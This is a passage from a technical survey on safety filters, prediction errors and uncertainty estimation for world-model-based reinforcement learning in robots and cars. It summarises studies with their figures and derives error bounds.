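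$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

Let $\Omega^*$ be the set of all states from which some policy can stay safe forever. If an action is certain to keep the system inside $\Omega^*$, a perfect filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with one that will.

The theorem holds because the filter keeps behaviour safe whatever the agent proposes, so the agent's return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. That policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so its return is the same with or without the filter. The highest return with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. The filtered environment is also an ordinary decision problem, so algorithms that converge in such problems converge here too. The filter adds no loss beyond that of the safety requirement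 itself, although an unsafe policy might still achieve a higher return.

The agent doesn't have to learn to be safe, but it depends on the filter. When the car on the road to the wall is at position 6 with speed 3, it must brake, and a perfect filter makes it brake whether the agent proposes to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer braking and may crash if someone later removes the filter. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend that developers deploy the policy with the filter it was trained with.

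The theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Retraining the filter on new data changes the environment the agent faces. The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect, which means it must identify exactly which actions have zero probability of failure. If random disturbances can cause a failure from any state, $\Omega^*$ is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

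Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. One used a learned safety value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a complete stop. The simulation-based filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter had some because of errors in its neural network, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. With both filters, final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In one task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent wasted less time on unsafe actions.

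These results support the theorem, but a robot with a learned world model may not achieve the same result. Zero violations depended on simulations that correctly predicted whether the car would stop, and a learned model can be wrong about this. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, not the earlier training of the backup policy and value function by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

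How much a filter reduces performance depends mainly on how many safe actions it rejects. The filter on the bag of Skittles did not reduce a good policy's performance, and in the maze with the movable block, the planner reached as many goals with the best filter as with none. But *SafeDojo* tests AEGIS, a filter that adjusts actions to keep the robot away from obstacles, and finds that adding it to a robot policy reduced completed tasks from 52% to 32% and safe successes from 39% to 28.5%. A larger share of completed tasks were free of collisions, but the robot completed far fewer tasks. Filters that also avoid situations where the world model is uncertain reject even more actions.

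Adding a filter after training can cause part of the loss. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of policies that kept attempting the same unsafe action, so the machine switched back and forth between the task policy and the backup policy. Training with the filter in place lets the agent learn which proposed actions make progress on the task. But if the filter is imperfect, the agent can also learn which dangerous actions it misses, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker.

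## How prediction errors become safety failures

A planner can cause a catastrophe even when its dynamics model and cost predictor are both accurate on held-out recordings. A team can infer safety from those test results only if the sensors reveal the danger in time to act, the predictions stay accurate over a whole rollout, the rollout is long enough to include the violation, and the planner's chosen plans resemble the test recordings. Any of these conditions can fail while the test scores remain high, even if the machine still behaves exactly as it did when the team recorded it.

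### A danger the camera can't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy use the term "estimation gap" for cases where the observations don't reveal whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. In their example, wax in a pan on a hotplate must not exceed 72°C. The filter with only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter that also had an infrared camera never failed. The world models learned from 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control.

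An ordinary accuracy test would have done little to reveal the problem. The linear classifier for overheated wax had an accuracy of 0.870 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.626. If a tenth of the images were unsafe, these figures would mean that it recognised about a third of the unsafe ones.

The researchers therefore propose a diagnostic based on mutual information, which measures how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. They estimate it from the classifier's log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label:

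$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{log loss of the classifier}}{H(Y)}$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the log loss of a forecaster who knows only how common unsafe labels are. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than this forecaster, and a score of 1 means it is always right and certain. The table also covers the other task, in which the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice.

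| Task and sensor | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, ordinary camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

A low score is a reason not to trust a classifier that uses this latent state. The image may still contain the information, though. The encoder may have dropped it, or a linear classifier may be unable to extract it.

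A second diagnostic gives the world model three steps of a held-out recording and has it predict the rest of a 16-step rollout, and a classifier then judges whether the outcome is safe. In the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of the samples, versus 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, the camera-only model predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. A backup policy trained in such a model gets little training signal to lift the pan, which may explain why the real arm left it on the hotplate.

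The summary scores for this test can also mislead. The infrared model had an F1 score of 0.986, but Kim and colleagues calculated it with safe outcomes as the positive class. About 10% of the samples in their breakdown were unsafe, and both models classified nearly a fifth of those as safe.

Training the camera-only model to reconstruct infrared images raised the F1 score from 0.899 to 0.943 and led its filter to lift the pan in every trial. The information score stayed low, at 0.15. On average, this filter intervened when the wax had an infrared brightness of 0.52, while the filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.70. The failure threshold was 0.75.

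In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. The ordinary camera shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the plate. The camera-only safety policy learned to stop on the plate, where the camera would never show a burn mark, and the vehicle overheated. When the policy also received infrared images, it learned to accelerate off the plate. This failure could not be predicted from the camera-only model's F1 score for rollouts, which was 0.927.

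Wang and colleagues explain that good task performance doesn't rule out these gaps, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

### A danger visible only once it has happened

The rice task illustrates what Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. An ordinary camera shows a spill very clearly (see the table), but it can't show whether an opaque bottle is full before anything comes out. The world models learned from 650 recordings of tilting and pouring, half of them with an empty bottle. More than five visible grains outside the bottle counted as a spill.

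The researchers then ran a policy trained to pour, with full bottles and the filter switched off. In each of 50 trials, they recorded the predicted risk for the chunk of actions that caused the spill. The camera-only model predicted a risk below 0.2 for more than half of these chunks. A second model, which also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper, did so for only one.

These two models had nearly identical F1 scores on the held-out rollouts, 0.988 and 0.991, because most samples were easy for both. When Kim and colleagues looked only at samples on which the models disagreed, the camera-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch 75%. A team comparing two models can run the same check on its existing held-out data.

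Some of the model's underestimation of risk was probably avoidable. A predictor that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones should estimate the risk of a steep tilt at about 50%, because half of the recorded bottles were full. Predictions below 20% suggest that the model was overconfident as well as unable to distinguish the bottles.

The researchers addressed this by lowering the risk threshold at which the filter intervenes, without changing the model. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on the 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12% of the chunks that cause a spill. The resulting threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, both filters allowed the pour 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and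 the filter with touch in 60%. The camera-only filter therefore limited spills by blocking most pours, including harmless ones.

### Hallucination along the rollout

Even when the sensors show everything relevant, a world model can predict a realistic future that won't happen. Researchers call this hallucination, by analogy with language models that generate false statements. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied it with a world model of 350 million parameters. They trained it on 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten more for later tests. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by the part of the model that fails:

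- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current image. The model may see an unfamiliar maze and reconstruct the walls of one from its training data, so it goes on to plan a route through the wrong maze.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the dynamics model largely ignores the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among examples and checked whether the prediction error rose by at least 10%. If it doesn't, braking and accelerating lead to much the same predicted future.
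- In scene-diverging hallucination, errors build up over a rollout until something impossible happens, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also tested three ways to detect hallucination without labels. One converts the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. Another measures how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of its computation. The third generates the next state several times with different random noise and compares the results. Since all three measures rise with motion in the scene, Hansen and Wang divided each by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the actual rollout error.

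Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from gaps in the training data. Each task in their data had the same number of recordings, but the recordings varied in length, so the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. When they continued training but sampled every task equally often, rollouts became more accurate and the model responded more to actions.

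In the ten new tasks, the main problem was perceptual. Before any retraining, the model's rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last image. The researchers collected 50 trajectories of random actions per task for retraining. When they retrained only the dynamics model, the rollouts were still 11 decibels worse than a repeated image. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than a repeated image.

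The type of new data also mattered. An MPC planner scored 0.276 out of 1 on the new tasks using the equally sampled model with no new data. Retraining on trajectories chosen for high predicted hallucination raised the score to 0.325, and retraining on expert or human play raised it to 0.362, but retraining on random actions lowered it to 0.228.

These are good results for task performance, but the study doesn't measure safety. The agent collected the data that scored 0.325 by carrying out the trajectories its model was most likely to get wrong, which would be reckless with a real car. More data would not have helped with the opaque bottle, because full and empty bottles look the same in every recording.

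*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) found that prediction errors concentrate in small parts of the scene. In rollouts from a world model for navigation, the most suspicious fifth of the image patches contained about a third of the error after one step and over 80% deep into a rollout. In one maze, the imagined agent had drifted by step 17 to an area the real agent never visited. The average error over the whole image can therefore be small even when the model has misplaced the one object that matters.

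One-step accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model performs over long rollouts. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model in a two-room task. Their one-step errors, relative to the error of predicting that nothing moves, were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116. Their success rates for distant goals were 80%, 14% and 26%, respectively, and the two more accurate versions did worse than random actions.

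### A bound on the error in predicted cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, limits how far errors in the learned cost predictor and dynamics model can distort a predicted total cost. Let $e_c$ be the largest error in the predicted cost of any single step, and let $e_P$ be the largest total-variation error of the dynamics model. The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, so if $e_P = 0.01$, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most one percentage point.

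For a fixed policy, let $J(s)$ be the true expected discounted cost from state $s$ and $\hat{J}(s)$ the model's prediction. Each consists of the cost of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state onwards. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[J(s')]$, gives

$$\hat{J}(s)-J(s) = \big(\hat{c}(s)-c(s)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[\hat{J}(s')-J(s')\big] + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[J(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[J(s')]\big)$$

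Here $P$ is the true distribution of the next state and $\hat{P}$ the predicted one. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $\hat{J}$ and $J$ in any state. The first term is at most $e_c$, and the second is at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the third, the model misplaces at most a share $e_P$ of the probability. Since $J$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, this changes the expected cost by at most $e_P\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together:

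$$\Delta \le e_c + \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,e_P}{1-\gamma} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \Delta \le \frac{e_c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Papers often measure the dynamics error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice $e_P$. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, does this, so its bound has an extra 2 in the denominator.

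With the cost and dynamics errors both at 0.01, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $1 + 99 = 100$. That is the largest discounted cost possible, so the bound gives no assurance. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$ out of a possible 10. Dynamics errors account for most of the bound in both cases because one wrong transition can affect the cost of every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes reward errors as much less severe than model errors.

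The bound is loose because it counts the same probability repeatedly. It adds a misplaced 1% at every step, so after more than 100 steps it has counted more than the whole distribution. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps, they share at least $(1-e_P)^t$ of their probability. For $c_{\max}=1$, this leads to

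$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_c}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}$$

which gives about 50.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.92 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound exists under the same assumptions. Their example translates easily into costs. Suppose an overheated motor never cools down and costs 1 at every step, for a total of 100. If the model predicts a cost of 0.99 and a 1% chance of cooling at each step, its predicted total is only 49.7. Two errors of one percentage point have hidden half of the cost.

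Most real errors do less damage than this, since they may cancel out, occur in states the agent never visits, or have no effect on the cost. The bound can also be loose because total variation ignores distance. If a deterministic model predicts a car's next position one millimetre too far to the left, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so $e_P$ is 1. For deterministic models, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures errors by distance and accounts for how strongly the system and its policy amplify small differences. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 1 millimetre, the prediction can be 72 millimetres off after 15 steps. With a factor of 0.8, the error stays within 5 millimetres. The paper's bound requires the amplification factor, after discounting, to be below 1, which may not be true for an unstable machine.

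### Why an average test error can mislead

A test on held-out data measures the average error, but the bound uses the largest error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that uses an average, but over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the learned model. Held-out data usually contains a different mix of states and actions. Suppose a model is perfect except near a cliff edge, where it is always wrong, and only one in 1,000 test transitions comes from there. Its average error is 0.001 on the test data, but 0.1 for a policy that spends a tenth of its time near the edge. The survey describes another version of the lemma, which adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

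Averaging over variables can also hide an error. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent goes through a door and then must go to the active goal. The researchers added noise to a variable in the agent's model that its choice of goal depended on. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, but the problem was not visible in the total prediction error.

### Violations beyond the horizon

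Prediction errors grow with the length of a rollout, so planners often use short rollouts. By the same reasoning, the error in the total undiscounted cost of an $H$-step plan is at most $He_c + c_{\max}e_P H(H-1)/2$. If both errors are 0.01 and $c_{\max} = 1$, this bound is 1.2 for a 15-step plan, whose total cost can be at most 15. The bound over a long horizon is too loose to be useful. But a short rollout can't include a violation that happens after it ends.

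Replanning helps only if the machine can still avoid the violation when it finally comes into view. Suppose a filter checks $H$ steps ahead, the machine carries out $m$ steps before the next check, and the backup policy needs $B$ steps' notice. A violation $H+1$ steps away passes the current check, and by the next one it is only $H+1-m$ steps away. The filter therefore needs

$$H \ge m + B - 1$$

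In the rice task, the filter checked chunks of 16 steps, and the arm carried out 8 of them before the next check. The backup policy therefore had to work with as little as 9 steps' notice, or 0.6 seconds at 15 steps per second. This is enough if holding the arm still stops the pour. The puck that Xu and colleagues used may need 13 steps to stop, so the same settings would be unsafe for it. The filter would have to look 20 steps ahead or check more often.

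A cost critic or a safety value function can estimate what happens after the rollout ends, so the planner is no longer limited to the rollout's horizon. However, the planner then depends on the accuracy of another learned function, which may have been trained on rollouts from the same faulty model.

### The planner finds what the predictor misses

Suppose a cost predictor correctly rejects 98% of unsafe plans. A planner generates many candidates, removes those that the predictor rejects and takes the one with the highest reward. If 50 of the candidates are unsafe and earn more than every safe plan, the planner will choose an unsafe one whenever at least one of the 50 passes. With independent errors, the probability of this is

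$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The predictor's 2% miss rate is accurate for a randomly chosen unsafe plan. But the planner selects for high reward among the plans that pass, and dangerous shortcuts often have a high reward.

In practice, the errors are rarely independent because the predictor tends to make the same error on similar plans. If the 50 plans form ten groups and the predictor always gives the same result for every plan in a group, the probability of a failure in any one situation falls to 18%. If it gives the same result for all 50, the probability falls to 2%. However, correlated errors are harder to correct because unsafe plans pass together, and replanning from a similar situation will probably let them through again.

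A planner that refines its candidates can also find misses that its initial sample didn't contain. The cross-entropy method samples more plans like those that score well, including any that score well by mistake, and the new plans may be unlike anything in the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which studies world models used to plan over short learned sequences of actions, gives an upper bound on the model's error for the planner's first candidates. The bound is the training error plus a penalty for the mismatch between the training data and the planner's sampling. It no longer directly applies once the planner starts refining its candidates.

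### Direct measurements

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners exploit errors in published world models. In one task, an agent had to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The cross-entropy planner compared 300 action sequences in each round to find the one that the model predicted would end closest to the goal. After every round, the researchers ran the current best plan in the simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

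In the door task, the planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems that its plan from at least one round had solved. Across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. So exploitation is common but not universal, and a team can check for it on about 50 problems in a simulator.

The door task shows why a held-out test can miss the problem. In the published training data, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and its validation error looked normal, presumably because the held-out data had the same fault. The planner exploited this mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate was 82%.

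Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped only partly. It lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% in the door task but left it at 16% in a task with a robot arm and a cube. In the cube task, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The model's predicted distance to the goal was nearly useless for recognising the failed plans.

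Tian and colleagues had more success by checking each plan for consistency. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total of the actions between them. The plan is penalized if this estimate differs from the planned total. The penalty raised the success rate from 39% to 76% in the door task and from 64% to 79% in the cube task, but did not significantly benefit planners that rarely lost a solution.

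Replanning also hid much of the problem. In the door task, the ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time when the agent could plan a second time and each search stopped after 10 rounds. That is reassuring if a bad first plan only misses the goal, but less so if it drives a car off a cliff.

More accurate predictions don't necessarily reduce the selection effect. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran 128 candidate plans for each situation in a simulator to compare the model's choice with the best available. Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 tests but clearly improved the choice of plan in only seven. In one test, the error fell by 23% but the chosen plans were no better.

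Prediction errors affect the choice of plan mainly when they differ between candidates. If the model places every predicted outcome too far to the left by the same amount, the ranking hardly changes, so correcting this error does little for the choice of plan. Errors that differ matter most when several plans are almost equally good, because the planner then tends to pick the one whose error makes it look best. For $L$ equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}$. The overestimate is about $2.2\sigma$ for 50 candidates and $2.5\sigma$ for 100. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that extra candidates soon stopped helping a planner that relied on predictions, but kept helping one that knew the true outcomes.

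Both studies measured progress towards a goal, not violations of a safety constraint. They are strong evidence that planners exploit errors in dynamics models, but they don't show how often a planner would choose a dangerous plan that a cost predictor wrongly rates as safe.

### Costs that are too low

An error shared by all candidate plans doesn't change their ranking, but it can be dangerous when a plan has to meet a budget. In the workshop example, the fast, moderate and slow routes had costs of 2, 0.4 and 0, and the budget was 0.5. A model that underestimates every cost by 80% predicts 0.4, 0.08 and 0, which keeps the ranking correct but makes the fast route appear to be within budget. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same distinction between critics. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still lead to the right action if it ranks the actions correctly, while a cost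 critic that underestimates can make a policy unsafe. A method that uses only relative costs is less vulnerable to underestimation, which is how Shmueli and Shperberg's agents could learn caution from a model that underestimated costs by about a third.

Training can make cost critics underestimate future costs. When an agent exceeds its budget, many algorithms choose the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose three actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates are 8, 10 and 12. The errors average zero, but the lowest estimate is 2 below the true cost. The algorithm then uses that estimate to update its cost estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error.

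*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's cost estimates with the actual discounted cost in two standard algorithms, one of them Lagrangian. The paper found each policy's actual cost by running it for 1,000 episodes. Across several environments, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training. An action with a high reward can then appear to be within the cost limit when it isn't.

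Gao and colleagues see underestimation of cost as a key cause of violations during training. Their remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduced violations substantially while keeping rewards comparable. Their measurements make the explanation plausible, but the remedy's success is weaker evidence for it, because extra cost near known unsafe states would make an agent more careful even if its critic had been accurate.

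### Small risks over many decisions

A risk that looks negligible for one decision can become large when a machine makes many. If each decision has an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 decisions is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

To keep this probability at 1%, the risk per decision has to be about one in 100,000. Confirming a risk that low with 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 independent test decisions with no failures.

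A controller that acts 15 times a second makes 1,000 decisions in just over a minute, but successive decisions are far from independent. If the outcome were the same for each run of 15 decisions, the 1,000 decisions would amount to only about 67 independent ones, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall to about 6%. In an extreme case with the same average risk of 0.1% per decision, one robot in 1,000 has a blind spot and fails at every decision, while the other 99.9% never fail.

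Correlated prediction errors can also cause many failures at once. If a fleet of cars uses the same cost predictor, an unusual snowfall that causes an error in one car may cause it in all of them on the same morning. A failure rate per decision doesn't show whether failures are isolated or clustered, so a team also needs to count failures per complete run and test under conditions that would affect many machines together.

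## Uncertainty estimates and statistical calibration

A robot can cope with a bad prediction more easily if it can detect that the prediction is unreliable. A car whose model was trained without data from icy roads can't predict how far it will slide on ice, but it can slow down if it detects that the road is unfamiliar. Researchers try to detect unreliable predictions by estimating the model's uncertainty. They also use statistical calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples or recent errors to keep the error rate within a stated limit.

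More data removes only some kinds of uncertainty. A drone's exact path in gusty wind stays unpredictable no matter how many flights a team records, and statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar road surface is epistemic, because recordings of that surface would reduce it. A safety method mainly needs to detect epistemic uncertainty, because when it is high, the model may be badly wrong without any sign of it in the prediction.

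### Planning against several plausible models

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models on the same data, each starting from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and can differ elsewhere. A Bayesian method instead samples plausible models from the posterior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters.

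Suppose five models predict costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 for a route, and the budget is 0.5. The average is 0.4, so a planner that relies on it accepts the route. A pessimistic planner uses the highest prediction, or the average plus one standard deviation (about 0.9), and rejects the route. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of plausible models, the strictest version of the constrained problem is

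$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_C(\pi, f) \le d$$

LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), extended this idea to agents that learn from images. It simulates sequences from recorded states and trains separate critics for the reward and each cost. It then improves the policy using optimistic reward estimates and pessimistic cost estimates, with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. LAMBDA collects its first data with a random policy unless the designer supplies a dataset, so its pessimistic cost estimates don't protect the machine during this initial collection.

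*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims for safety throughout learning. Its agent is optimistic about the unknown dynamics, which draws it towards situations where it can learn something, but pessimistic about the constraints, which limits it to plans that look safe despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that, under regularity assumptions about the dynamics and the constraints, the agent stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. It also reports state-of-the-art results on difficult exploration tasks from standard benchmarks and offers a practical variant for learning from images.

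The theory relies on a well-calibrated model, one whose predicted range of possibilities contains the true dynamics as often as it should. Ordinary training of a neural world model doesn't ensure this. Pessimism may also leave an agent with no permitted action when data are scarce, because some plausible model may predict disaster for every plan. This is probably why Thomas and colleagues got better results by averaging over their models.

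### Treating disagreement as a failure

Planning against high cost estimates works only if at least one model in the ensemble predicts the danger. If no recording shows a block tower falling, every model may fail to predict it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore treat high uncertainty itself as a failure. Their method, UNISafe, extends the latent safety filter by Nakamura and colleagues.

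In an example used to motivate UNISafe, a simulated car's world model has been trained without recordings of the car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives in, the predicted car jumps to a safe place outside. The predicted image looks normal, so a detector that checks only the predicted state does not flag it. UNISafe instead uses the current latent state and the proposed action to measure uncertainty about the transition.

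An ensemble of small networks, trained after the world model, predicts the next latent state. Each member $k$ outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution $p_k$, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero, because the spread is aleatoric. If two members make equally wide predictions whose centres are one standard deviation apart, $u$ is 0.12. At four standard deviations, $u$ is 0.67, close to the two-member maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

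UNISafe then replaces the failure margin $l(z)$ with

$$\tilde{l}(z,u) = \min\{\, l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest permitted uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the training stays the same. The value function now becomes negative if the robot can't avoid a known failure or an uncertain transition, and the backup policy learns to steer towards familiar situations.

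In a driving test, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region. The resulting filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

In another simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

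| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it replaced five times as many actions. The variant that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although the paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. That variant left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

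Seo and colleagues also used UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed a failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. They caution that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and that a separately trained ensemble may misrepresent the world model's uncertainty.

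### When the models agree and are wrong

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can make the same mistake. They learn from the same recordings, and in a latent world model they also share an encoder. If the encoder fails to represent an obstacle, every member predicts a clear path. Disagreement between models also cannot indicate whether an opaque bottle is full.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another reason for false agreement in the type of recurrent world model that Dreamer uses. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure run. For each agent, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. They then compared 50-step rollouts from two groups of starting states, those where the ensemble disagreed least and those where it disagreed most.

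Rollouts from unfamiliar states tended to drift back into regions of the latent space with plenty of training data. The ensemble's predictions agreed again there, even though the imagined movement no longer matched what the same actions would do in the simulator. In a comparison model that works directly with joint angles and speeds, rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and disagreement rose along with the error.

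In a latent model, disagreement can therefore show that the next prediction is uncertain without showing that the whole rollout has gone wrong. Berger and colleagues also found that the model overestimated returns when the familiar region contained successful behaviour. This plausibly results from training, since recordings from a skilled agent contain mostly successes. They describe their pictures of the drift as observations rather than definitive findings, because that part of the analysis is qualitative.

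For a safety filter, the risk is that an imagined car skids off the road and then drifts back onto it because most recordings show a road. UNISafe partly protects against this because its value function keeps the worst margin along a rollout, so a single step with high disagreement marks the whole rollout as unsafe. This doesn't help if the disagreement never rises.

### Carrying doubt through a rollout

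*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) responds to both problems by measuring how much experience supports a transition. Five heads in ten coin flips and 500 heads in 1,000 lead to the same prediction, but the second has much more evidence behind it. The paper's Lucid World Model (LucidWM) keeps the prediction and the amount of evidence separate.

It applies to world models whose latent state consists of categories. The network that predicts the next category also outputs a total amount of evidence $S$, from which the program calculates the doubt $u$ and the trust $C_n$ in the $n$-th imagined step:

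$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1-u_k}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The constant $W$ determines how quickly evidence reduces doubt, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest doubt allowed. With $W = 2$, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and evidence of 2 gives 50%. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence towards zero, and only recorded transitions counteract this penalty.

Trust can't recover within a rollout, because each step multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. If an imagined car leaves the road in a transition with a doubt of 50%, trust roughly halves and stays low even if the car returns to the road. Small doubts also compound. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a doubt of 5% at each of 15 steps reduces trust to about 54%.

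Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other uncertainty measures on four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze after training and checked whether each measure assigned higher uncertainty to images of the new room than to familiar images. LucidWM scored between 0.77 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ensemble of latent predictors scored between 0.33 and 0.83, so on some models it tended to assign higher uncertainty to the familiar images. In another test, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. LucidWM's uncertainty estimate rose more than any other measure's in every setting, though in one setting it rose by 15% and the next highest by 14%.

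A third test measured how much the average error of the remaining imagined steps fell after the least trusted fifth were removed. Choosing which steps to remove by compounded trust reduced the error by 32%, compared with 19% when using the doubt of single steps. But removing the latest steps worked about as well as using trust. Comparing steps at the same depth is therefore a better measure of what trust adds, and in that comparison it still reduced the error by up to 23%.

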